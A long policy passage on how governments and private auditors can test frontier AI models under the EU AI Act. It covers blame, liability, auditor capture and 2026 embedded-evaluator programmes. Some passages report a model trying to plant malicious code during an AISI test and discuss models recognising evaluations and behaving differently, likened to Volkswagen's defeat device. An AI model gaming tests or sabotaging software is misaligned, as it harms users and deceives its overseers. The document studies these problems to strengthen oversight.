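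- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what result was wanted.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters. The factories evidently expected the regulator to act once it received honest reports.

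Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the better pay. It also compared two ways of organising private auditors, so it doesn't show whether government inspectors would have done better.

The scheme would be harder to copy for AI than for pollution. Repeated measurements of the particles from a chimney should give similar readings, but two competent teams may disagree about how much a model helps an attacker. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, while only a few organisations can test a model for biological dangers. Still, a draw between three qualified organisations would prevent the provider from choosing the most lenient one. The central pool would need an independent manager, since a government that ran it could exclude auditors whose findings it disliked.

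### Safeguards under each arrangement

Using several evaluators helps under any arrangement. If two evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if both trained at the same company or use the same questions, so an authority should choose evaluators with different backgrounds and methods.

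Publishing evaluations helps guard against influence from both governments and companies. An authority could keep dangerous details secret but still announce that it had tested a model, who ran the test and what they concluded.

| Arrangement | Route for political pressure | Route to capture by providers | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff test | Commission delays or avoids a test for the sake of trade or industrial policy | Staff hope for jobs at providers and rely on their explanations | Statutory agency outside the Commission; paid cooling-off periods; published results |
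| Commission appoints experts | Commission picks the experts and the questions | Experts want future work from providers | Published appointments and results; cooling-off periods; several evaluators |
| Government institute tests by agreement | Ministers change its priorities | Developers can withhold the next model | Mandate and right of access in law; published results |
| Provider hires an auditor | Government threatens accreditation or public contracts | Auditor wants the provider to hire it again | Published reports; cooling-off periods; second evaluator for the gravest risks |
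| Auditor assigned at random and paid from a pool | Government controls who may join the pool | Few auditors, who meet the same providers repeatedly | Independent manager for the pool; repeat tests by a different evaluator |

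## Blame for wrong decisions and approval as a legal defence

An evaluator who withstands pressure from ministers and companies may still want to avoid blame. Officials who approve a dangerous product can expect angry headlines, while few people notice a good product that arrives late or never. Courts also assign blame when they decide whether an official check protects the manufacturer from liability and whether a careless checker must pay for the harm.

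### A small model of blame

Suppose that society loses 100 units when a regulator approves a harmful product and 25 when it refuses a safe one. If p is the chance that the product is harmful, the expected loss is 100p from approval and 25(1 − p) from refusal. Approval is the better choice when p is below 25/125, or 20 per cent.

Suppose the deciding official takes the full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for a wrong refusal. The official then counts a wrong refusal as a loss of 2.5 instead of 25, and prefers approval only when p is below 2.5/102.5, or about 2.4 per cent. If a product has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, society's expected loss is 10 from approving it and 22.5 from refusing it. The official's own expected losses are 10 and 2.25, so the official refuses it.

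| Share of the blame for a wrong refusal that reaches the official | Official refuses if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| All of it | 20% |
| Half | 11.1% |
| A quarter | 5.9% |
| A tenth | 2.4% |

The numbers are invented, and real officials also care about doing their job well. But the model shows that an honest, competent official can still refuse too often. Making the harm caused by delay more visible may therefore help.

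### What happened at the FDA

Drug approval offers the most evidence on blame, because critics have accused the FDA of excessive caution for half a century. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes a 1974 complaint by the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, that Congress had held too many hearings criticising an approval to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman's explanation is that the family of a patient killed by a drug can testify and point to a particular decision, whereas a patient who might have lived with a drug that never reached the market usually can't be identified.

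The FDA also faced pressure to approve drugs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that the industry's influence on the agency was 1,000 times greater than that of consumer groups. In 1974, 11 FDA scientists said that their superiors supported them when they recommended approval but harassed them when they questioned a drug. A later investigation found that managers had sidelined some of the more sceptical reviewers, but concluded that the industry did not dominate the agency.

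In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the 1962 law's requirement for proof of effectiveness had cost. He counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, he used figures on prescriptions and spending on doctors up to 1962 to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law. The prediction was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

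FDA officials replied at a Senate hearing in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had been roughly stable for 22 years, and that the overall decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman's model accounted for the earlier decline, and he called the agency's definition of an important drug subjective. The senators also objected to his use of demand to measure a drug's value, arguing that doctors often prescribe badly. An economist working for a government review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgement either way.

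The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more concrete case by listing drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not. According to Seidman, the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded in 1974 that some of these drugs offered modest gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. But the heart drug practolol, one example cited in the debate, was later found to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The American delay had therefore spared patients harm as well as denying them benefits.

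Neither Peltzman nor Wardell shows that fear of blame caused the delays. The law required long trials, so even an official with balanced incentives would have had to demand them. The closest thing to direct evidence is an episode between 1968 and 1972, when the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. The agency's managers began removing the bottleneck in 1970, and Wardell acknowledged in 1974 that decisions had improved markedly. Greater attention to delay may have helped, but Seidman could not establish whether the managers were responding to critics, to the industry or to their own convictions.

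### Reputation can also reward speed

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* gives a broader explanation than fear of blame. According to the publisher's summary, the book treats the FDA's reputation as the main source of its power and also one of the limits on it. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the most vivid event in building this reputation was FDA officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the American market. President Kennedy gave her a medal for it.

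Yet about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide, because experimental drugs needed no approval at the time. Seidman counted ten babies born with deformities after their mothers took tablets from American sources. Congress responded by tightening the rules on experiments, but the public remembered the FDA's refusal to approve the drug. The FDA had never approved those tablets, which probably helped protect its reputation.

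Regulators don't always protect their reputations by refusing approval. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a review deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues add that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear and be hard to measure. The deadline therefore raises the blame for delay, which may be why so many approvals came just before it. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, instead takes his account to mean that a regulator who feels uneasy about a product will delay or block it. Both reactions fit the small model, in which the official's threshold depends on who is watching and what they can see.

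### Too strict for some diseases, too lenient for others

If fear of blame were the only influence on the FDA, its standards should be too strict everywhere. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, found a more mixed picture. They looked at the usual statistical standard for drug trials, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass. (This is the error rate of a test, so its closeness to the 2.4 per cent in the small model is a coincidence.)

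Their method compares the same two errors as the small model. For each disease, they used the deaths and disability it causes to estimate the harm of rejecting a drug that works, and compared this with the harm of approving a useless drug that has side effects. They then calculated the trial size and pass mark that would minimise total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best error rate was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, around ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual limit was too lenient.

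An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives results for 25 diseases:

| Disease | Estimated severity (0 to 1) | Best error rate | Usual 2.5% limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | Too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | Too strict |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | Slightly too strict |
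| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | Too lenient |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | Too lenient |

The limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary by a critic of the FDA, still presents the paper as support for the claim that the agency "is far too conservative". The count of 20 supports that claim less than it appears to, because Montazerhodjat and Lo chose their diseases from the leading causes of early death in the United States. The limit would probably have been too lenient more often in a list of milder illnesses.

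The results also depend on the assumptions that, before the trial, every drug has a 50 per cent chance of working, and that the harm from side effects is the same for drugs for every disease. The calculation examines only a statistical convention, while FDA officials also consider other evidence. The pattern seems to result more from applying one rule to very different diseases than from general timidity. Fear of blame may still help keep the rule in place, because an official who follows a standard number is easier to defend than one who chose a different number for each disease.

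An AI regulator could make the same mistake by setting a single pass mark for all dangers. It should accept very few missed dangers when testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, even if that means some false alarms. It can accept more misses when testing for a minor fault that the provider can correct in a day.

### Why Article 92 may reverse the incentive

The FDA must approve a drug before a company can sell it, so delay protects the agency from blame for harm. A provider can sell an AI model in the EU without any decision by the AI Office. If the Office does nothing, the model stays on the market and nobody can say the Office approved it. The cautious choice for an FDA official is to ask for more tests, but for an AI Office official it may be not to test at all.

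Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a danger that would cause society 100 units of harm. A test would miss the danger one time in five, and the provider would fix whatever the test found. Testing then reduces the expected harm from 10 units to 2. But if harm occurs after a test that found nothing, the public may blame the Office fully, while an Office that never tested might get only a tenth of the blame.

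| | Expected harm to society | Expected blame if inaction carries a tenth of it | Expected blame if inaction carries half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office does not test | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Office tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If officials would get only a tenth as much blame for harm from an untested model as for harm from one they had tested, those who want to protect themselves would not test, although testing would prevent four-fifths of the harm. Testing would suit them only if it missed fewer than one danger in ten. If they would get half as much blame, testing would serve both their interests and society's. The example ignores the cost of testing, the risk of false alarms and the credit officials would get for finding a danger, which could be considerable. There is no evidence yet that the AI Office has avoided a test for this reason, and a lack of staff would explain a slow start just as well.

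Some parts of the EU system make the Office easier to blame for inaction. If the scientific panel issues a qualified alert and the Office closes it without testing, the Office can hardly claim later that it had no reason to look. The alert has this effect only if outsiders eventually learn of it. A published list of tested and untested models would have a similar effect, since journalists could ask why a particular model had not been tested.

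Appointing outside experts can spread the blame. According to Seidman, an FDA official once admitted that the agency sought outside advice partly as a way of "broadening responsibility". Sharing blame might make the AI Office more willing to test, because it would not have to defend a missed danger alone. It could also leave faults uncorrected, if the experts blame the Commission for a narrow assignment and the Commission blames the experts for a poor test.

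### When approval protects the manufacturer

A manufacturer has its own reason to want an official check, because if courts treat approval as proof that a product was safe enough, injured people can't win compensation. Two US Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, show how much this protection depends on the wording of the law.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law after one of its balloon catheters burst while a doctor was widening his blocked artery. But the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most thorough review of a device, and a 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that a successful lawsuit would amount to such a requirement, so most of the couple's claims failed. Justice Ruth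 Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to take away patients' right to compensation. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own rules.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld, by six to three, a jury verdict against a company whose drug and label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after the anti-nausea drug entered an artery during an injection, and the jury found that the label did not warn clearly enough against this method of injection. The Court reasoned that Congress had written no rule for drugs like the one for devices, and that the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. A company might escape such a claim with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

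The strength of approval as a legal defence also depends on the depth of the review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The FDA had compared the two products but had not examined the pacemaker's safety as premarket approval requires.

An AI provider resembles the drug company in *Wyeth* more than the device manufacturer in *Riegel*. It can change its safeguards or warnings at any time, generally without official permission. A legislature could still protect providers from liability in return for accepting tests, which would encourage them to take part. But people injured by a danger that the testers missed would bear their losses themselves, and the provider would have less reason to keep looking for faults after passing. California's SB 813 gives audited providers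 no such protection.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A model built into another company's product can count as a component, so the model's provider may be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Member states have to turn the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

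People can claim under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies can't use it to recover their own losses. A hospital that lost money in a cyberattack would need another legal basis for a claim, but a patient injured because a defective product failed during the attack might have a claim under the directive.

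A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including several that concern official rules and checks:

| Situation | Effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| Product meets the safety rules | Courts take this into account, but it is no general defence |
| Product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred | Court presumes that the product was defective; manufacturer can try to prove otherwise |
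| Following a legal requirement caused the defect | Manufacturer is not liable |
| Authority recalls the product or intervenes for safety reasons | Courts take this into account, but it does not create a presumption by itself |
| Third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm | Manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same |

The third row applies only when the law requires the conduct that caused the harm. If a law required every chatbot to give users a particular piece of medical advice, and that advice injured someone, the provider could cite the law as a defence. It could not do so if the law merely permitted the advice or the AI Office had never objected to it.

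The last row probably covers regulators as well. If a provider released a defective model and the AI Office missed the defect, the Office's omission should not reduce what the provider owes an injured user.

The effect of a breach of the AI Act in court is less clear. A claimant could argue that a provider of a model with systemic risk broke a mandatory safety rule by failing to evaluate it under Article 55. The provider might reply that Article 55 protects society against large-scale harm, not individual users against ordinary accidents. Courts have not settled this, and the answer will affect how much a finding by the AI Office would help an injured person's claim.

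### An evaluation that ends without findings

Suppose the AI Office tests a model, finds nothing alarming and takes no action. The model later contributes to an injury, and the provider tells the court that the regulator had already examined it. The directive gives this argument no special weight. It lists official interventions among the circumstances a court must consider but does not mention the absence of intervention. A judge may still take the evaluation into account, because the list isn't exhaustive.

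How much approval helps the provider's defence should depend on what the Office tested. An evaluation of whether the model could assist a cyberattack would be of little use in a case about dangerous medical advice. The provider would also have to show that the Office had examined the version that caused the injury.

The Commission's implementing regulation makes such an evaluation awkward to use as evidence. It sets out no formal way to close an evaluation, so the provider may have no document stating that the model passed. The Commission is required to issue a decision only when it closes proceedings it opened with a view to a fine. Such a decision means there are no grounds for a fine under the AI Act, which is a different question from whether a product was defective. If the case began with a complaint from a company that uses the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes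 it.

Even after that decision, the Commission may reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures it took don't work, if the information it gave was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If a provider relied on a closed case in court, the other side could therefore ask what has changed since it was closed.

The regulation also allows the provider to use documents from the Commission's file only in the proceedings in which it received them and in related cases about the application of the AI Act. A compensation claim under the Product Liability Directive would normally fall outside that limit. The injured person faces a similar obstacle, because the experts who ran the test must not disclose confidential information.

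An evaluation without findings is therefore a weak legal defence. The larger danger is outside court, where a provider could advertise that its model had "passed" an EU test. The Office could prevent this by stating in each closing letter what it tested, which version of the model it used, and that the result is not an approval.

### Who answers for an evaluator's mistake

If an evaluator carelessly overlooks a danger, an injured person may want to sue the evaluator as well as the provider. American law makes this difficult when the evaluator is a federal agency, because the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes decisions that involve discretion and policy judgement.

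The Supreme Court applied this exception to product checks in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire in the toilet of a Boeing 707 near Paris had killed most of the people on board in 1973. The airline and the victims' families argued that the American aviation authority should never have certified the aircraft, because its waste bin could not contain a fire. The authority had checked only a sample of the manufacturer's work. The court ruled unanimously that the government was not liable, because the exception protected the authority's decision about how closely to check a manufacturer with the limited staff it had.

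*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited this protection. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The court, again unanimous, held that the protection does not apply when a rule prescribes a specific step, because officials then have no discretion, so the family's case could continue.

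Under these two cases, an agency that writes "we may test for biological dangers" has more protection than one that writes "we must run these five tests before release". Agencies may therefore prefer vague rules, even though precise duties make an evaluator more accountable. The act doesn't make the US government liable for the negligence of independent contractors, such as appointed experts. An injured person may have to sue the contractor, who may have little money.

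Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The Court of Justice set the main conditions for liability in *Bergaderm* (2000). The institution must have committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals, and the breach must have directly caused the damage. Where the institution has wide discretion, it must have manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion.

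Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so someone injured by a model that the Office never tested would struggle to show a serious breach. A careless evaluation might be easier to challenge, though the injured person would still have to prove that a proper test would have prevented the injury. The Commission would probably be legally responsible for the work of experts who test on its behalf, but no court has ruled on this under the AI Act.

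A provider harmed by a wrong decision could have a stronger case, because it knows which decision hurt it and can often calculate the loss. Even so, compensation is uncertain. The Commission blocked Schneider Electric's takeover of Legrand in 2001, and an EU court annulled the decision the next year because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to respond to one of its objections. Schneider claimed well over €1 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice limited its compensation to the cost of taking part in the reopened procedure. If the AI Office wrongly forced a provider to withdraw a model, the provider might win its case and recover only a small part of its losses.

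Private certifiers don't have the protection that public authorities have, and the PIP breast implant cases show how unpredictable their liability can be. In *Schmitt* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland later that year. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal went further in 2021 and found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

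The threat of such claims gives private AI evaluators a reason to be careful that officials with immunity lack. But if one missed danger could bankrupt a small non-profit, it might refuse the riskiest tests or qualify its reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them. A legislature could require insurance and cap the liability of evaluators who followed an agreed procedure. The cap should not apply to an evaluator that concealed a result or reported a test it never ran.

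### When the test itself does harm

An evaluator can also harm people with no connection to the model or its provider. During AISI's test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, which could have harmed the project's users if its maintainer had accepted the code. Private testers face the same problem. Irregular, which evaluates models for AI developers, also had a testing incident in 2026.

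If the project's users had lost data, several parties might have shared responsibility, including AISI, which set the test conditions, and Anthropic, which trained and supplied the model. A court would probably ask who controlled the test environment, who could foresee the behaviour, and who could have stopped it. The model can't be liable, so the lack of an instruction to attack the project would not by itself excuse the people who ran the test.

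The injured users would also face different rules depending on the tester. AISI is part of a British government department, and British law generally allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. A claimant who sued in another country might first have to overcome state immunity, which limits lawsuits against foreign governments. A private evaluator such as Irregular has no such immunity, but its insurance may not cover a large attack. Its contract with the provider can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it.

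An outsider injured by a test under Article 92 would have to rely on Article 340. If the model escaped despite the evaluators' reasonable precautions, there might be no sufficiently serious breach and so no compensation from the EU. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no rules on keeping a model inside the test environment, on insurance or on compensation for outsiders.

The regulation could also make it harder to find out what went wrong. If the Commission has the provider switch off logging to protect the test questions, it loses an independent record of what the model did. The Commission should keep a complete record of its own, which an outside investigator could examine after an incident. Before each test, it should also agree in writing with the provider and the experts on who watches the model, who can stop it, who warns the people affected and who compensates them.

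## Combining regulator testing with private audits

A written agreement can settle who does what in a single test, but a law that combines state testing with private audits has to settle this for a whole industry. Four existing systems, one British and three American, divide the work in different ways.

| System | Who does the checking | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who receives the result |
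|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK "skilled person" reviews | Outside firm | Financial firm proposes and regulator approves, or regulator appoints | Firm under review | Regulator |
| US vehicle emissions | Manufacturer; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) retests a sample | EPA picks what to retest | Manufacturer pays for its own tests, plus fees to the EPA | EPA |
| US bank stress tests | Federal Reserve | No outside checker | Federal Reserve, which charges large banks for supervision | Federal Reserve, then the public |
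| US company audits | Private audit firm; a public board inspects a sample of its audits | Company's audit committee picks the auditor; board picks the audits | Company pays the auditor; a levy on listed companies pays for most of the board's work | Investors get the audit opinion; board publishes part of its findings |

### Skilled person reviews in Britain

Suppose the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, suspects that a bank's checks against money laundering are weak. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can order a review by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm. The FCA sets the questions and the deadline. The bank normally proposes a reviewer, whom the FCA can reject. Since 2013 the FCA has also been able to hire the reviewer itself and charge the bank. The reviewer examines files, interviews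 staff and reports to the FCA, which decides what to do.

The bank pays for the review but can't narrow its questions, which removes one of the main weaknesses of audits commissioned by companies. The reviewer may still hope for other work from the bank. Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the Commission choose its experts and their questions, but it doesn't make the provider pay for them. Requiring AI providers to pay, as banks do, would let the AI Office order more tests than its own budget allows.

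Skilled person reports are normally confidential, so the public depends on the regulator to act on them. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a review of how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. The regulator received the final report in September 2016 but published only summaries, more than a year later. A parliamentary committee released the full text in February 2018.

### Emissions tests and the Volkswagen fraud

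A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States. It tests the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds and stops, and sends the results to the EPA. The EPA then repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory, including about 15 to 20 per cent of those for fuel economy.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA, it did so using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

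The discovery came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in a Californian state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

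Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the authorities threatened to withhold certificates for its next models. The AI Office cannot make the same threat because it does not issue such certificates.

Repeating the same test wouldn't have helped, because a car that detects the test passes it every time, whoever runs it. The EPA responded by announcing that it would also test cars in other conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter.

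AI models can also recognise tests, possibly without any engineer intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. The closest equivalent to a road test for AI would be to examine records of real use, or to query the public version through ordinary customer accounts. A regulator would still need laboratory tests for dangers that rarely appear in ordinary use.

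### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes the scenario, which in 2025 had unemployment rising to 10 per cent and house prices falling by a third. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, and a bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests.

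This arrangement separates producing the raw data from judging it, as the FDA's review of drug trials does. Providers record their tests in different ways, so an AI regulator that wanted to score those records by its own method would first have to require a common format.

The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its models secret, partly because a bank that knew the model underestimated losses on one type of loan could buy more of those loans. Banks objected that they couldn't challenge a calculation they couldn't see, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and take comments on them. An AI regulator faces the same conflict, and could publish its scoring rules while keeping the test questions secret.

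### A public board that inspects auditors

After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Audit firms must register with the board to audit listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

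In 2023 the board's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected, and in 39 per cent the next year. The accounts may still have been correct, and the average audit is probably better than this because the inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. Even so, two decades of inspection have not made private audits reliably thorough.

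Predictability was a problem here too. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and revised some of the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI follows the board's example. Such a body could read the full record of an evaluation and judge whether it supports the auditor's conclusion. It would also need access to the model to find out whether the auditor had missed a danger. Stein and colleagues recommend that government institutes both review other auditors' work and do critical audits themselves, with funding from public money and industry fees.

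### The embedded evaluators of September 2026

AI companies are trying a voluntary arrangement that borrows from bank supervision. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

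Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control their own reports and to have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, didn't meet the second condition because, besides being paid for the evaluation, it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

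The companies also negotiated over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports.

Anthropic's terms for METR were much better than these reports suggested. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

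| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Set by topic; conversations mainly with pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models used only internally |

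The details about METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom at Anthropic. Others, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens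 this to contract work. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing and equipment, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

METR published two reports on Anthropic in the weeks after 15 October, but both came from earlier arrangements, so they can't show how well the new terms work. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic had a right of veto but made no redactions. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic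 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the full evidence could show competitors how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator bound by secrecy.

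Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners in the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose them or make them leave. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the published terms described here requires a report to a public authority, and a company could end its programme without breaking any law.

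### What a one-in-ten chance of a test is worth

A regulator that tests only a sample of models relies on the threat of a fine to influence the providers of the rest. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the AI Act's cap of 3 per cent allows a fine of €1.5 billion. If the AI Office has a 10 per cent chance of evaluating the provider's model and a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach when it does, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × €1.5 billion, or €75 million.

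A provider that cared only about the fine would therefore gain by skipping safety work that cost €100 million. The Office could remove that gain by raising the chance of evaluation to 13.3 per cent or the chance of detection to 66.7 per cent.

| Chance of evaluation | Chance of detecting the breach | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | €75 million |
| 20% | 50% | €150 million |
| 10% | 90% | €135 million |
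| 100% | 1% | €15 million |

The last row resembles the Volkswagen case. Testing every model with a test the models recognise deters less than testing one model in ten with a good test.

The calculation probably overstates the fine, because the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. Its July 2026 fines on Google came to about 0.22 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, although the law allowed up to 10 per cent. If it imposed the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum, the provider would pay €33 million, and the expected fine would be €1.65 million.

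However, a fine may be the smaller part of the provider's loss. If the model earns €10 billion a year in the EU and the Commission takes it off the market for three months, the provider loses €2.5 billion in revenue. If one in five detected breaches led to such an order, the expected cost would rise by €25 million. Customers and investors may also react. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days of the EPA's announcement. The calculation also leaves out compensation claims, legal costs and the possibility that the provider wins in court.

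It also assumes that only the Office can discover a breach. Suppose private evaluators have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it and must tell the Office. The chance that somebody finds it rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), and the expected fine at the cap rises from €75 million to €360 million. On these invented figures, a duty to report to the regulator adds far more deterrence than doubling the number of state tests. The gain disappears if the evaluators use the same tests as the Office or must keep their findings confidential.

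### Five choices for a legislator

A legislator should make these choices in order, since each limits the next.

1. **Which tests to reserve to the state.** The three-step logic of Stein and colleagues points to tests with severe possible harm and sensitive information, such as those for biological weapons. The list should be short enough for the authority to complete every test on it. *Warning sign:* providers release models while reserved tests are still waiting for staff.

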